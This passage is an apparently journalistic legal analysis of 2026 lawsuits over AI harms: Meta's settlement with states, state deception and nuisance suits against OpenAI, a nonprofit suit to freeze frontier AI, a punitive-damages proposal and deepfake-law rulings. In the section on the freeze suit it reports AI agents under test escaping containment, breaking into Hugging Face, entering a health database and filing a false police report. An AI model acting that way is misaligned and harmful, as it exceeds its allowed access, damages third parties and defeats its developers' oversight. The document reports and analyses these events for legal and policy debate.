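The rivals could come under those obligations by settling with the states, by becoming subject to state or federal laws that impose the same rules, or by complying voluntarily and verifiably. A new competitor could disrupt the arrangement if it had at least five million teenage users who spent half an hour a day on it for four months in a row.

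This gives the states a financial reason to extend Meta's terms to everyone else, through courts or legislatures. EFF thinks this incentive will spread age checks across the internet. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the states would keep going until they had dealt with "all of the problems in the entire industry", as quoted in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Meta published an open letter the same day urging YouTube and TikTok to follow it.

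The settlement is the most detailed set of safety duties to come out of any case against a technology company over harm to young people, but no judge or jury decided that the law requires any of them. A judge's approval makes the terms enforceable against Meta. It doesn't bind TikTok to a two-hour limit, although a plaintiff suing TikTok could cite Meta's limit to show that such a design is feasible.

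Meta also agreed to terms that a legislature might not have been able to impose. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP writes in *A view from DC* that lawmakers had long sought such a framework "but could not require" it. A company can challenge a statute under the First Amendment, but it largely gives up that defence when it signs an agreement. That makes a settlement quick and durable, but it puts people outside the negotiation at some disadvantage. Teenagers, Meta's competitors and adults who must now prove their age had no say in the terms.

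Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers "on notice" that they will not get five to seven years to work out how to treat minors. Seven weeks later, eight of the states that had settled with Meta sued OpenAI.

### How a safety statement becomes a standard

Florida sued OpenAI first, on June 1, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

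In a deception case, the judge or jury compares the product with what a reasonable person would have understood from the company's statements to consumers. Florida courts call a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, to their detriment. The state doesn't have to show that a particular buyer believed the statement. It also doesn't have to prove how safe a chatbot should be, because the company set that level itself when it described the product. If an app's maker says the app blocks all instructions for self-harm and it blocks 80%, the statement is false even if no competitor does better.

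This approach avoids several problems that private plaintiffs face. OpenAI wrote its own advertising, so Section 230 does little to protect the company from claims based on it. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a judge can rule on the advertisements without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech. The state also does not have to prove why a particular teenager died. However, Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the state cannot use it to compensate families. The state can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

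The size of a penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a judge counted a whole advertising campaign as one violation, the maximum would be $10,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted each of 50,000 Florida children who had opened an account, the maximum would be $500 million.

### Florida's complaint as an example

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) compares OpenAI's statements with facts that the state says contradict them. Some of these statements concern reliability. Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI's help pages recommend ChatGPT's research feature for "strategy, reports, and literature reviews", and its advertisements present the chatbot as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm. The state alleges that the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

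Against this, they cite an international study led by European broadcasters in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news were seriously flawed. They also cite a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. In one, the chatbot called school shootings "a perfect tool for the deep state".

The 45% figure covers four companies' assistants. Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, so ChatGPT's rate was below 38%. An error rate near one half would be strong evidence of deception, because a reasonable person would probably expect an expert to get basic facts right, but the study doesn't show that rate for ChatGPT. The researchers also collected the answers in May and June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the results don't measure the model Altman was praising. The quoted conversations prove that ChatGPT sometimes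 writes conspiracy theories, but they don't show how often.

OpenAI can also call Altman's line puffery, the legal term for boasting too vague for anyone to rely on. It can point to the notice in ChatGPT that the chatbot makes mistakes, which helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters' defamation claim. Florida would answer that a warning inside the app comes too late to correct an advertisement that has already brought the customer there.

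The safety statements vary in the same way. OpenAI says that safety is "core to our mission", which is hard to prove false because it describes an aim. Its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are more useful to the state. Florida's lawyers contrast those assurances with suicides and shootings in which they say ChatGPT played a part, and with tens of thousands of Florida users who they say are under 13. But a product can be called safe even if it sometimes causes harm, as cars are. Jurors would have to decide how many failures, and of what kind, make the word misleading, which is much like what jurors decide in a negligence case.

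The theory is most useful against promises that someone can check. The October complaints cite the age ratings of 12 and over and 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app, and its pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. In 2023 OpenAI had promised that research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so accountants could determine whether it kept the promise. But a parent choosing a homework helper may not have cared about that pledge. The age ratings matter more to parents, though it is harder to say exactly what OpenAI promised by claiming them.

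### Public nuisance and the duty of care

Florida also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the problem or pay for its removal, as Meta must in New Mexico. A nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so one could also be brought against a company that made no promises.

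Public nuisance law could reach almost anything that does widespread harm, and some courts have resisted it for that reason. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. Florida also has a precedent that makes nuisance suits harder. In 2001 a state appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, partly because they did not control what happened to guns after selling them. The court described the county's request as an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary".

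OpenAI has more control over its product than a gun maker does, because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers, can change the model overnight and can close any account. This answers the objection about control, but not the objection that the state is asking a judge to write regulations.

Besides the nuisance finding, Florida wants a judgment that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit. The state also wants orders that stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and a chance to opt out. It seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production.

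OpenAI could easily obey an order against calling ChatGPT safe by deleting the word. The order on data would require more, probably age checks much like Meta's, because OpenAI could not get parents' consent without knowing which users are minors. The judgment on a duty of care would go furthest, because it would extend the idea behind Judge Conway's Character.AI ruling from one boy to every consumer in the state. Florida also has the least precedent for that request.

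### Iowa and the testing of agents

Besides chatbots, the October complaints describe AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, committing computer crimes or acting deceptively against their users' wishes. They cite as evidence OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Only Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

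This count fits consumer law poorly and may matter more for that reason. A company testing an agent usually hasn't sold it yet, and the most likely victim is another company whose systems the agent enters. To argue deception, Iowa will need to identify a statement to consumers that the testing made false. If it argues unfairness or a general duty of care instead, a judge would have to decide what precautions a developer owes outsiders before release. None of the injury suits against OpenAI raises that question as directly, because they all involve a product that someone was already using.

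### Whether the law rewards silence

Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous chatbots. One advertises its product as safe for teenagers and publishes its safety rules, while the other promises nothing. A state can use safety statements as evidence only against the first company. The easiest way for that company to comply is to stop making such statements, which makes nobody safer.

The Florida complaint gives a small example of how easily a company can change its wording. OpenAI used to tell users that the memory feature made ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat". It now says the feature makes responses more relevant and personalised, which is harder to dispute. The complaint does not explain the change, but any company worried about deception claims would have reason to do the same. Such a company would also have reason to publish less about its failures, now that admissions about the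 agent incident have appeared in eight complaints.

A company that never claims its product is safe can still be liable, though. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive if what remains misleads people. This could apply to a company that markets a chatbot for homework and knows, but does not disclose, that its safeguards fail in long conversations. Most states also bar *unfair* practices, whether or not the company said anything. Under a common test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

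Those rules would cover the second company. But they bring back the weighing of risks and benefits that deception law had let the state avoid, along with disputes about what the company knew. The objection is therefore right about the simplest version of the states' theory, which judges OpenAI only against its own statements. That version can make companies honest about safety, but it doesn't stop them from selling a dangerous product if they are honest about the danger.

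Companies also have a commercial reason to speak about safety, since parents and schools want assurances and may leave a company that offers none for one that does. In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. Replying to the October suits in a statement quoted by Newsroom America, it said it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and mentioned parental controls and break reminders. It also conceded that "no system can be perfect", a qualification that makes a safety claim easier to defend.

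OpenAI added that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable point, because a judgment against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. Meta made a similar complaint about its rivals and had it written into the settlement.

### Nine courts and one set of claims

Nearly identical claims are now before nine state courts. Florida's lawyers disclaimed any federal claim, and a state does not count as a citizen of any state for federal jurisdiction, so OpenAI cannot easily move the cases to federal court as Tesla did. California can coordinate lawsuits within the state, and federal judges can combine federal ones, but no court can combine cases that are in different states' courts, such as those of Iowa and Arizona.

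Nine judges will therefore apply nine statutes to much the same advertisements. They may disagree about whether "safe" is puffery or whether nuisance law covers software. A win for OpenAI in Kansas would not protect it in Montana, where the state also relies on privacy law. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to negotiate a single agreement. But the states are in a weaker bargaining position than they were against Meta in 2023, when 42 attorneys general from both parties took part in the litigation. Eight sued OpenAI in October, and all but Arizona's are Republicans.

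Kentucky has tried the same approach against a smaller company. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws, alleging that the company's chatbots endangered children. The case appears to be unresolved, and the company entered bankruptcy in October. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit to enforce its consumer laws, but Kentucky would have to collect any penalty alongside the company's other creditors. An injunction would be more valuable if the state could persuade a court to apply it to whoever ends up running the app.

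## The suit to freeze frontier AI development

The states want OpenAI to change how it markets and tests its products. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California judge to go much further and bar five companies from building AI more capable than what they already have.

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, which is also handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

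The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. The second would bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

### The case for a freeze

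In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from the closed environments where OpenAI was testing them, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with this incident, which the nonprofits say OpenAI discovered only days later. They add that other agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. According to the complaint, several companies were soon investigating thousands of such events.

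These incidents differ so much in seriousness that their total is hard to interpret. Getting around a paywall is minor compared with breaking into another company's systems. But the July incident is not in dispute. As Hetzscholdt (2026) points out in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, OpenAI acknowledged it and Hugging Face published its own findings.

The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. SpaceX's Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". In 2015 Sam Altman said AI would probably end the world, but "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. A judge might not treat Altman's remark as OpenAI's own statement, because it sounds like a joke and he made it four years before he became the company's chief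 executive. Amodei was already running Anthropic when he gave his estimate.

The nonprofits argue that the companies do not understand how their systems work and have no reliable way to control them, so every gain in capability adds to the danger. Hetzscholdt, a commentator who finds the nonprofits' evidence of risk substantial, objects that incomplete understanding is not the same as a lack of control. He argues that nobody can predict everything about an aircraft or a medicine, yet people use both because others assess and manage the risks. The comparison also helps the nonprofits, because a manufacturer needs a federal agency's approval before selling a new airliner or drug.

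Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida had made a similar demand in September, when it asked the judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the nonprofits' case.

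### What the Unfair Competition Law allows

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Despite the name, the plaintiff doesn't have to be a competitor. A private plaintiff cannot win damages, only an injunction or the return of money the defendant took. A judge decides the case without a jury and can stop someone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, which matters here because the nonprofits mostly fear harm that hasn't happened yet.

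Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of some other law. Suppose a restaurant pours grease into the sewer, breaching a city ordinance that only the city can enforce. A neighbouring shop that paid to clear the blocked pipe could sue over that breach under the Unfair Competition Law.

The "unfair" branch covers practices that break no other law. California's appeals courts disagree about how to apply it in consumer suits. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice. Others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy in a specific statute, and still others use the substantial-injury test that many other states apply.

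### Whether the nonprofits lost money or property

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under this law on the public's behalf. Voters then limited private suits to people who had "lost money or property" because of the practice they were challenging. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers. In press accounts of the suit, none of them claims that an AI agent broke into its computers.

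That may be enough under a 2023 ruling in a dispute over health insurance. The insurer Aetna had restricted doctors in its network from referring patients to doctors outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sued over the policy, as Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds Organizational Plaintiffs Have Standing to Sue Under UCL* (2023) explains. The association could not sue over its members' losses, so it had to show a loss of its own. It pointed to the staff time it had spent responding to the policy. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), Justice Kelli Evans wrote for the state's Supreme Court that staff time spent this way can count as lost money or property.

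The law firm GMSR quotes the conditions the court attached: the organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing. Public Citizen easily meets the first condition. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder argument to make because it exists to campaign about AI, so it has to explain why its spending on that work was a loss. The case could probably continue if only one plaintiff had standing.

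The nonprofits must also connect the spending to each defendant. News reports cited in the complaint attribute the July breach and the attempts on the library and the health database to OpenAI's models, and the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents to Anthropic's. Google, Meta and SpaceX can question whether anything they did cost anyone money.

Still, standing is probably the nonprofits' easiest problem, and it explains why they sued in state court. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" in federal court merely by campaigning against the defendant's actions.

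### Which law the companies broke

Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Practice | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones | Companies' statements that it is approaching | No state or federal statute bans it |
| Developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence | Companies' stated aims | No statute bans it, and experts disagree about what would count |
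| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Executives' warnings | Nobody can measure the risk precisely |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The July incident and later ones | Anti-hacking statutes generally require intent or knowledge |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | The July incident | OpenAI was testing those agents, not selling them |

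California's main anti-hacking statute, which looks like the obvious source for the claim about hacking, punishes someone who *knowingly* gets into a computer without permission. No one at OpenAI seems to have known what the agents were doing, so to apply the statute, a judge would have to attribute the agents' actions to the company or find that its staff knew what was likely to happen.

Public nuisance law avoids that problem. California defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people. According to Swenson, the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers, which closely follows that definition. A private person can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different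 from everyone else's. The nonprofits borrow nuisance through the Unfair Competition Law, so they can argue that their diverted spending is injury enough. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes a separate federal suit that pleads nuisance directly, alongside defective design and failure to warn.

California's courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The nonprofits can use the executives' warnings to prove similar knowledge. In the paint case, however, the lead was already on the walls, and doctors knew what it did to children. In 2005 another California appeals court rejected nuisance and unfair-competition claims by cities and counties against gun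 makers. The makers had also long known that criminals used their products, but the cities and counties had not shown that the makers' sales practices put guns in criminals' hands.

The nonprofits have a stronger case about agents that attack other people's computers, because that harm has happened and could easily happen again. They would find it much harder to show that merely developing a more capable model is a nuisance, because a model that nobody has finished training hasn't yet interfered with anyone's health or property.

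### Whether a judge should decide

Even if the nonprofits have a valid claim, the judge can refuse to hear it, which California courts call abstention. A judge may abstain when an injunction would require the court to make decisions about complex economic policy or do an agency's work. A judge may also abstain when the court would have to supervise the injunction constantly and the plaintiff has a better remedy elsewhere.

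In 2007 a state appeals court approved abstention in a suit over nursing homes. State law required 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day, and the plaintiff said the homes provided less. The court thought the state health department was better placed to check compliance. A different panel allowed a similar suit in 2012, so judges have considerable discretion. But a judge who is reluctant to calculate nursing hours is unlikely to want to rank language models by capability.

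The "unfair" branch makes this worse for the nonprofits. If the judge used the balancing test, she would have to decide a very large policy question, whether a small chance of an enormous disaster outweighs all the benefits that better models might bring in medicine and elsewhere.

The companies can also quote Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs. In its statement on the July incident, *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, the group called on Congress to require safety tests, independent audits and incident reports, and to empower regulators to remove dangerous systems. A judge could reasonably conclude that Public Citizen wanted a regulator and was asking her to act as one. She might also note that California's legislature, in its 2025 law on frontier AI, chose to make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents without limiting how capable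 their models could be.

The nonprofits can answer that abstention makes sense when an agency can do the work, and Congress has given no agency the job of approving AI models. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026 asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it set no mandatory timeline or penalty. Asking for a new law also doesn't stop the nonprofits from suing under existing ones. This answer is fair for the request to stop agents from hacking, which judges can understand without inventing a policy. It is much weaker for the full freeze, particularly because Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and have stressed the need to regulate AI.

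### What the injunction would forbid

A judge can punish a company for contempt if it disobeys an injunction, so the order has to make clear what the company may not do. An order against training "more capable" models would not make that clear. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that answers fewer science questions correctly than its best existing one but writes better software. Lawyers could argue for months about whether Anthropic had broken the order. Training a safer model might also break it, since following instructions more reliably is a capability.

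The baseline is also a problem. If the judge measured each company against its own best system, the company that was behind on November 12 would have to stay behind. Microsoft and every developer in China could continue development, because an injunction binds only the defendants and those who act with them. The freeze could therefore let companies outside the suit take the lead. This concern is a version of the Trump administration's main objection to regulating AI.

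Getting a freeze quickly would be harder still. A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Stopping five of the world's largest AI developers for a year could cost them many billions of dollars, and no nonprofit could guarantee that amount. An injunction issued after a trial doesn't require a bond, but by then the November 2026 baseline would be years old.

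A judge could issue a narrower order requiring the companies to keep agents off the internet during tests unless an outside expert had checked the barriers, and to stop the tests after any breach. That would directly address the July incident, and someone could verify compliance. It would also resemble the voluntary pause OpenAI says it has made, which ends when safeguards are ready. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also want a conditional order, which would bar it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. No one knows how to certify that, so the states' condition might work much like a ban.

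Some AI users are suing for the opposite reason, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" and slow their development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. That suit makes it risky for the companies to settle with the nonprofits as Meta settled with the states, because a joint promise to slow down could become evidence of collusion. A company that slows down under a court order has a much better defence.

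### The free-speech objection

The companies could also argue that a freeze would violate the First Amendment. Models produce text, and an order against a future model would block that text before anyone could read it. Courts call an order that blocks speech in advance a prior restraint and almost never allow one. If the judge treated the freeze as a prior restraint, the nonprofits would very probably lose.

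They have two precedents for resisting it. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop as a public nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The state was acting against the prostitution, not the sale of books. An order against hacking is similar, since breaking into a server isn't speech even if the agent does it by writing code. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld an injunction against posting the program online, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

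Even under that standard, the full freeze would probably restrict too much. It would stop a company from training a model that improved only at translating poetry, as well as one that improved at designing viruses. A limit on particular dangerous abilities, or on agents' access to outside computers, would be easier to defend.

Hetzscholdt calls the case for this injunction "considerably more difficult" than the case that AI is risky, and that seems right. Lawyers had expressed doubts about such suits before the nonprofits filed theirs. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, they answered "not so fast" to the question of whether anyone can sue to stop an existential threat before disaster strikes.

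### When damages cannot cover the harm

The usual alternative to an injunction is to wait for the injury and make the company pay. Liability deters a company because it expects to pay for the harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it owns. A company with $100 billion would lose the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability would also fail in the very worst case, because no court would be left to hear the claim.

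Insurance solves the problem for ordinary risks, since the insurer pays and charges careless customers more, but it may not work for an AI catastrophe. Two days before the suit, Anthropic amended the prospectus for a share offering in which it hoped to raise up to $64.35 billion. The nonprofits quote its warning to investors about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite.

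Companies write pessimistically in a prospectus because investors can sue over risks left out. Anthropic warned of such an incident in its prospectus without estimating how likely it was. Still, the warning would make it awkward for the company to argue later that ordinary damages and insurance are enough to keep developers careful.

### Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he reasons that a system capable of causing an uninsurable disaster may first cause smaller harm in much the same way. When someone sues over the smaller harm, he argues, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took, without requiring the plaintiff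 to prove malice or recklessness. Weil would also have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that careful companies would be liable too.

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $100 billion runs AI agents with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Because the company could pay only the first $100 billion of damages, it bears $1 million of that expected loss, and other people bear the other $99 million.

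The same agents have a 1-in-100 chance per year of a near miss that does $5 million of damage. To make the company bear the missing $99 million, the court divides it by 0.01, the probability of a near miss, and awards $9.9 billion in punitive damages on top of the $5 million in compensation.

The company can buy a safeguard for $30 million a year that halves both risks.

| Expected liability per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
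|---|---|---|
| Compensation for near misses | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Catastrophe, up to the company's assets | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $99 million | $49.5 million |
| Total | $100.05 million | $50.03 million |

Under ordinary liability, the safeguard saves the company $525,000, which is less than it costs, so a company that cares only about money doesn't buy it. With Weil's punitive damages, it saves about $50 million, far more than it costs.

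The July incident could be the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Agents escaped their containment and attacked a third party, and the damage seems to have been limited. But the injured party would have to sue, and an AI company that does business with the developer may prefer to settle quietly.

Insolvency is still a problem when near misses are rare. If they were ten times rarer in the example, the award would be $99 billion, nearly everything the company owns, and if they were rarer still, the company could not pay. The proposal therefore works only for dangers that produce near misses fairly often. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce none, nor would a model whose first serious misuse was a successful biological attack.

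The company's lawyers would also dispute the probabilities. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $99 billion, and at 1 in a million it would fall to $990 million. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities. Amodei's 25% wouldn't help, because it is an estimate for AI's whole future, not for one company's agents over a year. Weil could fairly reply that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which almost everyone in the industry rejects.

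Punitive damages law is a further obstacle. The award in the example is 1,980 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy due process. The Court has sometimes let courts consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, but in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a company directly for injuries to people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone killed in a catastrophe. California also requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so its legislature would have to change the law before a court there could adopt Weil's version.

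Deception suits already give companies a reason to say less about their failures, and awards this large would make that reason much stronger. OpenAI might not have acknowledged the Hugging Face breach if an admission could cost it $9.9 billion. Weil's scheme would need a duty to report incidents, with penalties severe enough that a company would lose more by concealing an incident than by reporting it.

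Weil would require developers to carry insurance, partly so that insurers would inspect them and charge more for dangerous practices. Anthropic's warning weakens this proposal less than it seems to, because insurers would cover near misses and the awards that follow them, not the catastrophe itself. An insurer might manage a $9.9 billion risk by sharing it with others. But California bars insurers from paying punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should feel the punishment, so the legislature would also have to change that rule.

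Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when insurers would not cover the worst accident. Each American reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident all the operators would contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Their liability is capped at that amount, which gives them a poor incentive to prevent a larger disaster, so the main protection is a federal regulator that can refuse to license a reactor or shut one down.

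## California's deepfake and training-data laws under the First Amendment

Families, states and nonprofits are mostly asking judges to recognise duties that no legislature has written, but California's legislature wrote some AI duties into law in 2024. People and companies covered by those laws sued to stop the state from enforcing them. In 2025 a federal judge blocked two laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. In March 2026 another federal judge refused to block a law that requires AI developers to describe their training data. Both rulings matter for newer laws in California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety plans, because a company could raise the same free-speech objections to those laws.

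### Two laws against election deepfakes

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her own candidacy. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws against such material.

Assembly Bill (AB) 2839 applied to people who distributed deepfakes. It covered media that falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something, if a reasonable person would take it for authentic and it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue whoever posted or reposted it. Satirists were exempt only if they added a label saying that they had manipulated the video.

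AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, later joined him. The video site Rumble and X Corp., which runs the social network X, challenged AB 2655. All the challenges went to Judge John Mendez in Sacramento.

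At a hearing on August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230 preempts AB 2655. Whether to take down a user's post is a publisher's decision, so a state that penalises a platform for leaving a video up imposes liability that Section 230 rules out. Mendez said that platforms such as X "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to The Daily Signal's *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) confirms the ruling. California agreed not to enforce the law against online services, so Mendez did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

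Section 230 did not protect Kohls, because he had made his videos himself. He had to rely on the First Amendment, so Mendez had to consider how serious the danger was and whether California could have dealt with it in another way. Neither question had mattered for AB 2655. Congress could also allow another law like AB 2655 by amending Section 230, but no legislature can override the First Amendment by statute.

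### How AB 2839 failed strict scrutiny

Mendez struck down AB 2839 on August 29 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He first found that the law singled out speech for its content, because it applied only to elections and only to false depictions. It also favoured one viewpoint, since it would have banned a fake video of a candidate drunk but allowed one of the same candidate pulling a child from a river. And it set easier rules for broadcasters, and for candidates who faked footage of themselves, than for other people.

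California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez answered that only the person harmed can sue for defamation, and that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie. Under AB 2839, any recipient could sue over a fake that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm.

Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny, as both sides agreed he should. California met the first requirement by showing a compelling interest. He accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and cited robocalls that allegedly used a fake of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

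California failed the second requirement, that it use the least restrictive means. Mendez thought the state could have relied on existing law, such as defamation and copyright, limited the new law to demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or let only the injured candidates sue. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for officials to correct them. Mendez preferred the evidence of the plaintiffs' expert, who said that the chatbot Grok and X's Community Notes, where users correct each other's posts, already flag misinformation on a large scale.

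This is the least convincing part of the ruling. A candidate defamed two days before an election can't get a judgment in time, and X can drop Community Notes whenever it likes. But California had the burden of proof and hadn't shown that it had tried anything less restrictive. The state would probably have lost anyway, because the law punished only fakes that hurt candidates, not ones that flattered them.

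Requiring labels on satire did not resolve the law's First Amendment problems. In many videos the required text would have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California argued that the law did not cover Kohls's work, although it had earlier conceded that a voter might think the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer would not take a position. Mendez cited this as evidence that the law was too vague for people to know what it prohibited.

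His injunction stops Bonta and the secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. It does not protect anyone else who posts a deepfake, and a private citizen who received one of Kohls's videos could in theory still sue him. The two laws California lost restricted speakers and platforms, and neither imposed any duty on the companies that make deepfake software.

### Minnesota's deepfake cases

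Minnesota passed its election-deepfake law in May 2023. The law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person depicted. It applies only if the person spreading the deepfake knew or should have known that it was fake and intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.

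Kohls and a state legislator challenged this law too. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that his videos were obvious parodies that nobody would think were authentic, so he was in no danger of prosecution and could not sue. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld her refusal to grant an injunction in February 2026. Kohls had reached a ruling in California partly because that state had conceded that voters might believe his videos.

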